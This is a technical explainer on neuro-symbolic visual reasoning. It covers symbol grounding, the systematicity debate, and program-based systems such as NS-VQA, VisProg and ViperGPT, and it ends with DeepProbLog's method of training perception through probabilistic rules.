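# Combining neural perception with symbolic reasoning: how it is done and how well it generalises

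## Background: images, symbols and the claims made for combining them

Neuro-symbolic systems pair a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning. In the kind that works on images, the network turns a picture into a list of discrete statements, such as "object 1 is a red cube", and a program or a set of logical rules derives an answer from the list. The main alternative is an end-to-end model, a single network trained to go straight from image and question to answer. Advocates of the combination claim that it generalises better to situations missing from its training data, and that one perception network can be used for many types of problem.

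### From pixels to an answer

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the connection weights, adds the results and passes on some function of the sum. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough labelled pictures, the network can give a probability that a patch of pixels shows a cube, using only its weights and no explicit definition of a cube.

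Suppose a picture shows a red cube to the left of a blue sphere. A network called the concept extractor identifies concepts in the picture, meaning named properties such as an object's colour or shape. It usually assigns a probability to each concept. For example, object 1 might be red with probability 0.97 and orange with probability 0.03. Keeping only the most probable values gives a list of symbolic facts, which are discrete statements that rules can use: red(1), cube(1), blue(2), sphere(2), left_of(1, 2).

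Suppose someone now asks what colour the object to the right of the cube is. The list has no facts about "right", so the system uses a rule that if X is left of Y, then Y is right of X. The inference layer, the part that applies the rules, finds the cube (object 1), derives right_of(2, 1), looks up the colour of object 2 and returns "blue". A person wrote this rule, but rules can also be learned or generated by a language model. The same rule works unchanged if the objects are a yellow cube and a green cone.

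Neither the network nor the rules could do this job alone. Concepts are complicated functions of the pixels, and in practice nobody can specify them by hand, as Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The rules therefore have nothing to work on until a network supplies the facts. A network can learn to read the picture and even answer the question, but nothing in its design forces it to treat "left of" the same way for cones as for cubes. Both objections go back to arguments about the human mind from around 1990.

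### The symbol grounding problem

The complaint about symbols comes from Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. On his definition, a symbol system manipulates and combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and people can interpret the whole system as being about something. But that interpretation is in people's heads. Harnad compares the system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. In the example above, the inference layer would derive right_of(2, 1) from left_of(1, 2) even if there were no picture.

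Harnad proposed a hybrid solution in which neural networks would learn the features that distinguish horses from everything a person might confuse with them. The name "horse" would then serve as an elementary symbol with a causal link to the world, and descriptions built from such names would inherit that link. Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes could in principle recognise a zebra on first seeing one, after being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. On this account, pure symbol systems lack the connection between symbols and things, which pure networks have, but pure networks cannot compose.

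Present-day systems depart from this proposal in an important way. Their separate inference layer is very nearly the kind of autonomous symbolic module, added to perception, that Harnad rejected. Harnad also wanted something deeper than engineers usually do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that *The Symbol Grounding Problem* concerns representations that mean something in themselves, regardless of who interprets them. In work on neuro-symbolic systems, grounding is the link between a symbol and what it is meant to stand for in the image, and the practical test is whether the symbol "red" is active when, and only when, something red is present.

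### Systematicity, and whether networks have it

The complaint about networks came two years earlier. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observe that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this pattern systematicity. Memorising a phrase book doesn't produce it, because any sentence in the book can be learned without the others. If a mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, anyone who can think one has the parts needed to think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that networks offer no such explanation, because their weights follow the statistics of their training, and having a pattern of activity for one thought doesn't imply having one for the other.

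Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point to perception. They would expect an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle to be able to learn the reverse. An image model that handles a red cube left of a blue sphere but fails when the two swap places would violate the same expectation. They treat this link between abilities separately from productivity, the capacity to handle expressions of unlimited length, because productivity rests on an idealisation that their opponents did not accept.

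They also concede that a network can implement a symbol system. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the resulting argument as a dilemma. Either networks lack compositional machinery and should fail tests that require it, or they have it and merely implement the symbolic theory. The second possibility matters to a theory of mind, but it is no objection for someone who wants a working system.

The best-known reply disputes the first horn of the dilemma. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on 100,000 small tasks. The network had only 1.4 million weights and no symbolic parts. All the tasks used the same eight invented words, but each had its own randomly generated, hidden grammar that determined their meanings. A task might show that "dax"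 means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, and then ask for "fep" applied to a word that had appeared only by itself. On a test that 25 people also took, the network gave the algebraic answer 82.4% of the time and the people 80.7%. The most systematic version of the network made no errors when it gave its single best answer. On one part of SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands into action sequences, this training cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%.

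Lake and Baroni also report that the network failed every SCAN item that required a longer output than it had practised, and every item with new sentence structures on a second benchmark. They conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks. They did not test it on images.

Critics then examined the released models more closely. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that, ignoring labels, 179 of the 200 validation tasks used a set of operations already present in training, so memorised patterns could explain much of the success. On the three worst tasks the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of queries correctly, and in the worst it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". They use these results to argue for hybrid architectures. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge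 Still Stands*, generated 100 new strings in the grammar that Lake and Baroni had used for their main test. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. It could learn to repeat an item two to eight times, the range it had practised, but not one or nine times. When they retrained it without rules of length four, it could not reliably handle rules of that length.

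These results refute the claim that this particular network is perfectly systematic. They are weaker evidence against networks in general, since the model is tiny and handles only strings of coloured discs. Nobody tested people on the new strings either, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. They also object that behaving systematically is different from explaining why a system must behave that way, an objection that no test score can settle. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise reads Fodor and Pylyshyn as making a claim about internal representations.

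### The case for one large network

Fodor and Pylyshyn's concession that networks can implement symbol systems can also be used to argue for the other side. Training on enough varied data might push a network into building such a system, giving its users the benefits without anybody choosing concepts or writing rules. Woydt and colleagues present a version of this argument as the main alternative to their own position. Researchers have traced, inside language models, circuits (groups of components that work together) that act in a symbol-like way although nobody trained for them. Woydt and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether more scale will bring the rest of the ability.

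There is some evidence that symbol-like mechanisms also emerge from ordinary training in vision-language models (VLMs), which are large pretrained networks that take images and text and produce text. To tell a picture of a red square and a blue circle from one of a blue square and a red circle, a VLM has to bind each colour to the right shape, because both pictures contain the same four properties. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that VLMs do this with indices based on position and independent of content. The models attach colour and shape to a marker for "the thing at this place", which works much like "object 1" in a list of facts. When the models bound features wrongly, the errors traced back to failures of these mechanisms, which were not yet dependable in the models of mid-2025.

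Reliable generalisation to new combinations depends partly on the training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of familiar concepts, and that more data of the same sort did not fix the problem. More variety did help, both more values per concept and more of the possible combinations. The paper also proves that if the network's internal representation has a linear structure, so that colour and shape make separate contributions that add up, two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect generalisation to all the rest. Supporters of large models can fairly respond to the poor scores by pointing out that pictures gathered from the web are far more varied than a laboratory set. Lake and Baroni suggest another approach, in which image models get specialised practice in combining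 features and relations.

The end-to-end model has another advantage, unrelated to systematicity. A list of facts includes only what its designer thought to name, so it can't be used to answer a question about an unlisted scratch on the cube, even though the scratch is visible in the pixels. Woydt and colleagues grant that visual patterns and motion sequences, whose concepts are fluid, are hard for classical symbolic systems. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite a score of 58% for GPT-4 on Lake and Baroni's task, but this is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind them.

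End-to-end training doesn't guarantee that a model can recombine what it has learned. People find out by testing the model, and it may still fail on a combination they haven't tested. Advocates of combining neural perception with symbolic reasoning think they have an argument that covers the untested cases too.

### The conditional argument

Suppose the extractor identifies the concepts in an image correctly, and the rules are correct and complete, meaning that the true concepts always determine one answer and that answer is right. Then the system's answer is right, even if the combination of concepts is rare or never occurred in training.

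With eight colours and three shapes there are 24 kinds of object, so a row of five objects can take 24⁵ forms, or nearly eight million. Combining a neural extractor with symbolic rules is attractive because the training set doesn't have to cover all of these rows. The extractor only has to learn to recognise the eight colours and three shapes, and the rules can then be applied to any row.

Marconato and colleagues confirm the logical half for four widely studied designs, showing that each gives an answer that agrees with the rules whenever the extractor puts all its probability on one set of concepts. If the task is to add two handwritten digits and the extractor is certain that they are 2 and 3, the answer will be 5, even if the second digit was really an 8. The guarantee covers only agreement with the rules, so whether the answer is true still depends on the two suppositions.

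An extractor's errors accumulate across a scene. If it reads each object's colour correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all the colours in a ten-object scene right only about 60% of the time. In the remaining scenes, even flawless counting rules work from wrong input. Errors can also be consistent and hidden. An extractor trained only on final answers may learn a reasoning shortcut, a wrong reading of the concepts that still yields the right answers under the rules. Evaluation therefore needs both concept accuracy (how often the concepts are read correctly) and task accuracy (how often the final answer is correct). Marconato and colleagues point out that reusing an extractor for another task, one of the main benefits claimed for these systems, depends on the concepts being well grounded.

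The rules can give the wrong answer even when the system recognises every concept correctly. If "zebra" is defined as a horse with stripes, the system will classify a horse in a striped blanket as a zebra. Marconato and colleagues use the example of a simplified driving task in which the car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. That rule lets the car drive on when there is a fallen tree. Sometimes nobody knows the rule, and the system must find one that explains a few examples, a task called rule induction. The rule it finds can fit every example and still be wrong about the next case.

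### Six things that "generalises" can mean

An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in a stated way from the training data. Some of these tests measure compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes the difference in such tests as one that a compositional strategy would handle easily. Claims for neuro-symbolic systems also cover other kinds of change, and each kind tests a different part of the system.

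| What changes | Example | What the combination needs |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of attributes | Red cubes and blue spheres in training, a blue cube in the test | An extractor that reads colour independently of shape |
| Number of objects | Two objects in training, ten in the test | An extractor that finds every object and makes few errors on each |
| Questions | "What colour is the cube?" in training, "How many things are right of the cube?" in the test | A correct translation of the new question into steps the inference layer can run |
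| Rules | A game in which cubes beat spheres, then one in which spheres beat cubes | Correct new rules, and concepts that mean what their names suggest |
| Visual domain | Computer-drawn shapes in training, photographs in the test | An extractor that works on the new pixels |
| Problem type (coverage) | From questions about a scene to planning how to stack the objects | Concepts and a rule language rich enough to express the new problem |

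The combination should do best on new questions and new rules, because the images can stay the same and people can replace the explicit part directly. It has no built-in advantage in a new visual domain, where the pixels are as unfamiliar to the extractor as to any other network. The rules can easily handle new combinations of attributes, but they depend on the extractor, which is a trained network. If every cube in its training data was red, it may have learned redness as part of what a cube looks like. The large drops in performance on unseen combinations could then occur in the extractor, before the rules are applied.

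Coverage is the range of problem types that a system can express and solve, and it is separate from accuracy on any of them. A system can answer every question about cubes and spheres correctly yet have no way to represent a question about a bus timetable. A VLM accepts any question that can be put into words, so it starts with a large advantage in coverage, even where its answers are wrong.

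## Detecting the objects first, then running a program over them

One way to combine perception and rules is to build them separately and connect them. A vision network lists the objects in the picture, a second component translates the question into a short program, and an interpreter runs the program over the list. Researchers developed this design between 2015 and 2019, mostly on computer-drawn scenes. Since 2022 they have built it largely from pretrained models, which accept a far wider range of questions.

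### CLEVR, a test made of programs

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced the benchmark on which the early systems competed. It was designed to keep systems from answering correctly by picking up on cues instead of reasoning. A network trained on ordinary photographs can learn to answer "snow" whenever someone asks what covers the ground, because people tend to ask that about snowy pictures. To control such biases, Johnson and colleagues generated 100,000 images and about a million questions by computer.

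Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, is small or large, is made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and has one of eight colours. The four spatial relations (left, right, behind, in front) have exact geometric definitions.

Every question comes with a program that computes the answer from the true description of the scene. The program for "How many red things are there?" takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The questions belong to 90 families, each with one program template and about four ways of wording the question. The generator rejects ill-posed questions, such as one about "the cube" in a scene with several cubes, and balances the answers. A model given the question without the picture names the right colour about one time in eight, which is chance.

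These choices also favour the pipeline. A program produced every answer, so any system that recovers the program and the list of objects will always answer correctly. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's world might score well but fail to generalise to real settings. A high score on CLEVR is therefore evidence that a pipeline works when its concepts and operations match those of the test.

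### Neural module networks

The forerunner of the pipeline used programs but had no list of facts. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) started from the observation that questions share parts. For example, answering where a dog is and what colour it is both require finding the dog. They trained small networks called modules, each meant for one job, and connected them differently for each question.

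*Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes five modules. "Find" highlights a region of the picture, "transform" moves the highlight, "combine" merges two highlights, "describe" produces an answer about the highlighted region, and "measure" handles questions of existence and number. To find the colour of the thing left of a cube, the system would chain find, transform and describe. The modules pass each other attention maps, which are grids of weights over the picture, so the system has no explicit record that a particular object is a cube.

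The arrangement came from an existing grammatical parser built for general text. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) identifies this parsing step as the method's bottleneck, and Johnson and colleagues found that the parsing heuristics could not handle CLEVR's long questions. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues trained a network to predict the arrangement instead. On CLEVR, it made nearly 50% fewer errors than the best attention-based models of the time.

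### NS-VQA: a table of objects and a deterministic executor

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the attention maps with an explicit table and the learned modules with ordinary code. Its visual question answering system, NS-VQA, has three parts.

The scene parser is the concept extractor. A detection network, Mask R-CNN, outlines each object, discards detections that score below 0.9 and predicts colour, material, size and shape. A second network takes the cut-out object and the whole image and estimates the object's position in three dimensions. Yi and colleagues trained both networks on 4,000 rendered images in which every object was outlined and labelled with all its attributes. The output is a table of less than 100 bytes per image, which the rest of the system uses instead of the pixels.

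The question parser is a network like those used to translate between languages. It reads the question word by word and outputs a sequence of program steps. The executor does the inference using a collection of Python functions, one for each possible step. Each function takes the output of the one before it. The same table and program always give the same answer.

One of the system's own examples has six objects. The table also holds their coordinates, which this question doesn't need.

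| Object | Colour | Material | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey | rubber | sphere | large |
| 2 | grey | metal | cube | small |
| 3 | grey | rubber | cylinder | large |
| 4 | red | metal | sphere | large |
| 5 | red | metal | sphere | small |
| 6 | yellow | rubber | cube | small |

The question is what the grey ball of the same size as the cylinder is made of. The parser turns it into eight steps:

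| Program step | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | takes the whole table | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| `filter_shape[cylinder]` | keeps only cylinders | 3 |
| `unique` | picks out the one object left | object 3 |
| `same_size` | finds the other objects of that size | 1, 4 |
| `filter_color[gray]` | drops the red ball | 1 |
| `filter_shape[sphere]` | keeps only balls | 1 |
| `unique` | picks out the one object left | object 1 |
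| `query_material` | looks up its material | rubber |

Mistakes are easy to trace afterwards because a reader can check every line, but they can be hard to notice when the program runs. If the scene parser had labelled object 1 as metal, the same eight steps would have run without an error and returned "metal". If it had labelled the cylinder as small, `same_size` would have returned objects 2, 5 and 6, the filters would have removed all three, and the second `unique` would have had no object to select. When the output of one step has the wrong type for the next, NS-VQA picks an answer at random from the possible outputs of the last step. For a question about material, that guess is right half the time.

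### Learning to write programs from 270 examples

Earlier systems that used CLEVR's programs had trained on all 700,000 of them. Yi and colleagues first trained the parser on 270, three from each family. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the parser generated a program, the executor ran it, and the parser received a reward if the answer was right. This second phase needs questions with answers but no further programs.

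Accuracy on CLEVR depended heavily on how many programs the system was first trained on, rising from 74.4% with 90 programs to 89.5% with 180 and 99.8% with 270. The 99.8% result also required all the question-answer pairs in the training set, which were used in the second phase. MAC, an end-to-end model from the same year, reached 98.9% on the full training set without any programs, and people score 92.6%. By 2018, the two approaches had similar overall accuracy on CLEVR and differed more in which labels they needed and whether anyone could inspect their steps.

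Rewarding a parser for correct answers doesn't guarantee that it learns correct programs. With 500 annotated programs, NS-VQA recovered the true program for 88% of questions. An earlier system by Johnson's group recovered only half, even with 9,000 annotations, and often reached the right answer through a long, wrong program. NS-VQA made milder errors of this kind. When asked for the colour of the thing in front of a brown object, it once added an unnecessary step that intersected the result with the list of all objects. That step was harmless, but a parser can also learn a program that happens to give the right answer in the training scenes and fails elsewhere, which is the language-side counterpart of a reasoning shortcut.

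### The Concept Learner: dropping the attribute labels

NS-VQA still needed labels for the colour, shape, size and material of every object in its training images. Rendered scenes come with these labels, but labelling photographs takes a lot of work. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for both these labels and the annotated programs. Its system learns what "red" looks like from questions and answers, but it starts with an object detector trained on 4,000 images with a box drawn around each object.

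Instead of a table entry, each concept has an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a direction in a space. There is one space for colour, another for shape, and so on. A small network for each attribute maps an object's visual features into the matching space, where the system compares the object with the embeddings of the concepts. For a cube, the calculation is in essence

P(object is a cube) = σ((s − γ) / τ)

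where s is the cosine similarity between the object's shape vector and the embedding of "cube", which is 1 when the two point the same way. The constant γ sets the similarity at which the probability is one half, τ sets how sharply it rises, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the illustrative values γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.27.

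The program has to run on these probabilities. If it used hard yes-or-no decisions, a tiny change in the network's weights would usually leave the answer unchanged, so training would get no useful gradient. Mao and colleagues therefore represent a set of objects by giving each object a probability of belonging to it, and redefine each operation to work on these probabilities. For each object, "filter" takes the smaller of the probability that it was already in the set and the probability that it has the property. "Exist" takes the largest probability in the set, and "count" adds them all up. The answer then changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use errors in the answer to correct the perception network.

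Suppose a scene has three objects, and the system gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being red. It adds these to get a count of 1.8. If the correct count is 2, training increases the total by raising all three probabilities, even though the third object isn't red. Only questions about other scenes can correct this. At the start of training, when every probability is close to a guess, a wrong answer to a complicated question about a crowded scene gives almost no information about which object caused the error.

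The remedy is a curriculum that starts with short questions about single objects in scenes of at most three objects, moves on to relations such as "behind", and ends with the full set of questions and scenes of up to ten objects. Mao and colleagues report that both the scenes and the questions must get harder gradually. When they started with crowded scenes, perception accuracy stayed near chance, even on the easiest questions, and when they started with hard questions, the joint training of perception and parser did not converge.

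The parser gets no example programs, so it also has to learn from answers. In the later stage of training, the system searches through all possible programs for a question and keeps those that give the right answer. Some do so by luck, since "the red thing left of the sphere" and "the red thing left of the cube" can be the same object in one picture. The training rule gives more weight to programs to which the parser already assigns a high probability. Programs that succeed by luck in one scene fail in others, so they get less weight over many scenes.

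The Concept Learner reached 98.9% on CLEVR with 5,000 training images, less than a tenth of the usual 70,000, and 20 questions per image. Mao and colleagues also measured its concept accuracy, which was about 99% for object properties and somewhat lower for spatial relations. MAC's accuracy fell to 67.3% when it was trained on a tenth of the images. This comparison is good evidence that explicit structure reduces the data needed when the structure fits the problem. But the fit here was very close, because people supplied the list of words that name concepts and the thirteen operations, which are the ones CLEVR's generator uses.

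In the same work, Mao and colleagues ran a small test of whether one perception component could serve a second kind of problem, matching captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" to pictures. They wrote a new mini-language for the task and trained only a new parser, reusing the concepts unchanged. The system matched 97.0% correctly, against 68.9% for a conventional network. The pictures were still CLEVR-style scenes, and the captions all had one form.

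### A language model writes the program

Even the Concept Learner needed a parser trained for each new kind of question. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) avoided all task-specific training by using GPT-3, a large language model, to write the program. The prompt for their system, VisProg, contains at most about two dozen instructions, each with a hand-written program, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 then writes a program for the new instruction without seeing the picture.

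Each line of a VisProg program calls one of 20 modules and stores the result under a name that later lines can use. Some modules are pretrained networks that find objects, detect faces or answer simple questions about part of the picture. Others crop images or do arithmetic. An interpreter runs the program line by line and keeps a visual record of every intermediate result. In one example, the question is whether a small truck is to the left or the right of some people wearing helmets. The program locates the people, crops the area to their left, checks it for a small truck, and returns "left" if there is one and "right" otherwise. This last step is a typical weak point of generated programs, because the program returns "right" whenever the detector finds no truck on the left, even if the detector missed one there or the picture contains no truck.

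With the same modules in different arrangements, VisProg answered questions about single photographs, checked statements about pairs of photographs, tagged people and objects by name, and edited images on request. This was a much wider range of tasks than any CLEVR system covered. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 cases per task to find the sources of error. For questions about single photographs, the most common source was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the cases. For statements about pairs, the main weakness was the network that answered simple questions, and they estimated that a better one could improve performance by up to 24%.

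*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) goes further and lets the language model write unrestricted Python. The model, OpenAI's Codex, receives the names, inputs and outputs of the available vision functions, a sentence on what each does, and some examples of use. It doesn't receive the functions' code, so anyone can swap in a better detector without changing the rest.

In ViperGPT's best-known example, the picture shows two children and some muffins, and the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. The program calls `find("muffin")`, which returns eight image patches, and `find("kid")`, which returns two. It divides the first count by the second and returns 4. Codex interpreted "fair" as "divide equally", the detector supplied the two lists, and Python did the division. The division is exact for any number of muffins, if the detector finds them all.

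ViperGPT looks up facts about the scene as the program needs them instead of building a full table first, so the properties worth recording don't have to be chosen in advance. Because the program is written in Python, it can also use loops, sorting and conditions. ViperGPT answered questions about videos without a video model by looping over the frames to find when an event happened, then inspecting the frames after it. Context in the prompt can also change the program's logic. Codex generated opposite tests for which car was on the correct side of the road, depending on whether the prompt gave the photograph's location as Britain or the United States.

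Surís and colleagues describe the result as faithful by construction, unlike neural module networks, whose jointly trained modules often failed to learn the jobs their names suggest. This holds for the Python steps but less so for `simple_query`, which passes a question to an end-to-end vision-language model (VLM) and returns its answer. When most of the difficulty sits inside such a call, the program adds little to the kind of model it is supposed to improve on. *PropTest* (2024) notes that generated programs are only worth running if they are right more often, on average, than the VLM the system would otherwise fall back on. It automatically generates tests for each program to catch errors such as an answer of the wrong type.

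### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Several successors try to extend the set of functions automatically. VADAR, a 2025 system, has a language model invent new functions after reading the questions but before solving any of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Transductive Visual Programming* that 94.2% of VADAR's programs still relied on the basic functions. Their own system solves problems first, using five basic tools, and stores the solutions that a VLM judges to be good. It then groups similar solutions and has a language model turn each recurring pattern, such as computing the ratio of two objects' real sizes, into a new function. The system adds a function to its library only if the stored solutions still run, and mostly still give acceptable answers, after being rewritten to use it.

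The system called only learned functions in 36.3% of its programs. These functions improved accuracy modestly, and most of the benefit came from letting the system look up its earlier solutions. On 501 questions about three-dimensional layouts, the full system scored 33.3%, against 31.7% for a version that could look up earlier solutions but had only the basic tools.

*VisualCoding* (2026) aims for reliability more than range. It uses labelled examples to develop one program for a whole family of tasks, then freezes the program. It also learns a rule for recognising inputs the program handles correctly, and uses the program's answer only for those. This avoids the risk of running a new, untested program for every question, but each new family of tasks needs its own labelled examples.

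VisProg and ViperGPT write the whole program before processing the image, so they can't revise it if something unexpected happens, such as a detector returning no objects. In *SpatialClaw* (2026), a VLM writes and runs one block of Python at a time, using each result to decide on the next block. Its instructions require at least two independent lines of evidence for any spatial conclusion, for example a geometric computation and a visual check. *VTOS* (2026) notes that commercial systems now build image manipulation directly into their models' reasoning, which makes the boundary between a pipeline and an end-to-end model harder to draw. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) drops the program and converts the output of vision tools into structured text for the VLM to reason over.

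*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) is one of the newest systems and the closest to the original design. It has a VLM write an explicit description of the puzzle in a picture, including the objects, relations, constraints and goal. The same VLM then writes a program that receives this description but has no access to the image. This restores the strict separation of NS-VQA, although the format of the description is not fixed in advance. The VLM can crop the image, measure colours or outline connected areas to check a doubtful detail, and it can revise the description and the program independently.

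In one puzzle, a player must push a box to a flag in as few pushes as possible. The VLM on its own got the flag's position wrong, missed a wall and answered 2. With Vis2State, it recorded the positions of the player, box, flag and walls, and a standard search over all legal moves found the minimum of 4.

Jin and colleagues tested each component separately, using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four sets of visual puzzles. On the set that required the most search and computation, the model alone scored 82.3%. Inspection tools and code together raised this to 96.9%, and an explicit description, a separate list of facts, added another 0.9 points. On the hardest set, the three scores were 35.5%, 43.1% and 49.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the inspection tools and code, while the description added between about one and six points. The full system also wrote 1.7 to 2.8 times as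 much text as the version without the description.

To test whether the programs depend on the description, Jin and colleagues took 400 puzzles that the system had solved, edited the description so that the right answer changed, and reran the original program. It gave the new right answer in 98.0% of cases on one puzzle set and 93.5% on another. Because they chose only puzzles that the system had already solved, these figures don't measure how often the description is correct. Getting the description right seems to be the harder part, since Vis2State corrected 75.9% of the model's errors in search and computation, but only 55.4% of its errors in perception and 50.8% of its errors in working out the relevant relations and rules.

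### What limits coverage

The questions this design can answer are limited by its vocabulary of concepts, its set of program operations, and the parser or language model that writes the program. If a question falls outside any of these limits, accurate perception does not help.

| System | Concepts | Operations | Source of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA (2018) | 15 attribute values and positions | Fixed functions for CLEVR | Network trained on 270 programs, then on answers |
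| Concept Learner (2019) | Listed words, with meanings learned from answers | 13 fixed operations | Network trained on answers |
| VisProg (2022) | Phrases that pretrained vision models accept | 20 modules | GPT-3, from examples in the prompt |
| ViperGPT (2023) | Phrases that pretrained vision models accept | Python and a set of vision functions | Codex, from a description of the functions |
| Vis2State (2026) | Whatever the VLM writes down | Python, without access to the image | The VLM, with repeated revision |

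Pretrained models relax the limit on vocabulary the most. Adding scratches to NS-VQA's vocabulary would require labelling them in the training images and retraining the network. When Yi and colleagues moved their system to scenes from the video game Minecraft, they had to define new categories, such as wolf, pig and tree, and train on 9,000 new images. ViperGPT's `find` function accepts any short noun phrase, including "scratch", but it may not recognise what the phrase names. An open vocabulary also makes concept accuracy hard to measure. Surís and colleagues say that checking each module's intermediate output is impractical because nobody has labelled the right answers. Instead, they replaced modules with uninformative defaults and measured how far the final score fell, which shows how much a module matters but not how often it is right.

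These systems are now limited mostly by what they can perceive, rather than by which operations they can perform. The Concept Learner's thirteen operations include counting and comparing but not addition, so it can't work out how many corners the cubes in a scene have altogether, even though it recognises every cube. Python removes that restriction for anything that can be computed from the facts. Many new questions only need VisProg's existing modules in a new order, so *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) goes too far in objecting that VisProg needs a new module for every new type of question. The objection is right about questions that need a new kind of perception. If no function reads text or estimates the tilt of a surface, the program can't answer questions that depend on that information. Adding such a function to VisProg is easy when a pretrained model for it exists,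 because it takes only one new Python class and some examples that show the language model how to call it.

Program writing was the most limited part of the early systems. NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR's generated questions, but at most 67.8% when people asked about the same kind of pictures in their own words. Language models handle free wording far better and need no training on annotated programs. In NS-VQA, people wrote the executor's functions once and could check them once, and only the short sequence of steps varied. ViperGPT writes new logic for each question, so the conditional argument now also requires every piece of that logic to be correct. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports that a single incorrect program brought ViperGPT's accuracy on a digit-addition task down to almost 0%. Better code-writing models reduce this risk. Running the code and revising it catches crashes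 and some absurd results, but not a plausible program that computes the wrong thing.

The vision models can misread an image even when the program is perfect, and a pipeline of pretrained parts has no built-in way to learn from these mistakes. The Concept Learner could pass an error in the answer back to its perception because every step was smooth, but ordinary Python code doesn't allow that. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) makes this possible for VisProg by turning each program into a graph of probabilities, so that right answers can be used to fine-tune the vision models. In one example, the detector found fruit in a picture that contained none, so the program returned "yes". After fine-tuning, the detector found no fruit and the same program returned "no".

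## Training the perception through the rules

The second main way of building these systems is to express the rules as arithmetic on probabilities. Training can then pass errors in the final answer back through the rules to adjust the concept extractor, without labels for the concepts. This isn't possible with ordinary program code. The Concept Learner expressed CLEVR's thirteen operations as arithmetic on probabilities, and several families of methods do the same for logical rules in general.

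### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). Each training item consists of two pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used collection, and the sum of the digits. A programmer supplies the rule of addition, and the network has to learn to recognise the digits without labels for individual digits.

Suppose that, partway through training, the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5. It gives the second picture 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 2. If the two readings are independent, there are four combinations:

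| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

The label for this pair is 7. Two combinations produce this label, so the system gives it a probability of 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, which training has to raise.

A sum of 7 rules out 3 + 2 and 5 + 4, leaving 3 + 4 with 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, of the remaining probability. Training moves each picture's probabilities towards their values given the sum, so the 3 should rise from 0.80 and the 4 from 0.60, both towards 0.86. The second picture gets the larger correction because its 4 started with a lower probability, and the fairly high probability of a 3 in the first picture makes a 4 more likely. One step of gradient descent on the network's output scores, with a step size of 1, raises the 3 to 0.82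 and the 4 to 0.71. The probability of 3 + 4 is now 0.58 and that of 5 + 2 is 0.05, which gives the sum 7 a total of about 0.64.

The stronger explanation therefore gains probability at the expense of the weaker one. If the digits were 5 and 2, this step moved the network towards the wrong reading. Only other pairs can correct it, which is possible because the same network reads every picture. A sum of 18, for example, requires two nines. Once the network recognises nines, a nine in a pair with the sum 14 shows that the other digit is a 5. In other tasks, a wrong reading can fit every answer in the training set, and this is called a reasoning shortcut.

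The calculation has the same form for any rules and any number of concepts:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every c that is consistent with y under the rules

Here x is the image, y is an answer, and c is a complete assignment of concepts, such as (3, 4). Training minimises −ln P(y | x), averaged over the training set. If the rules allow several answers for the same concepts, Marconato and colleagues also divide by a constant so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one.

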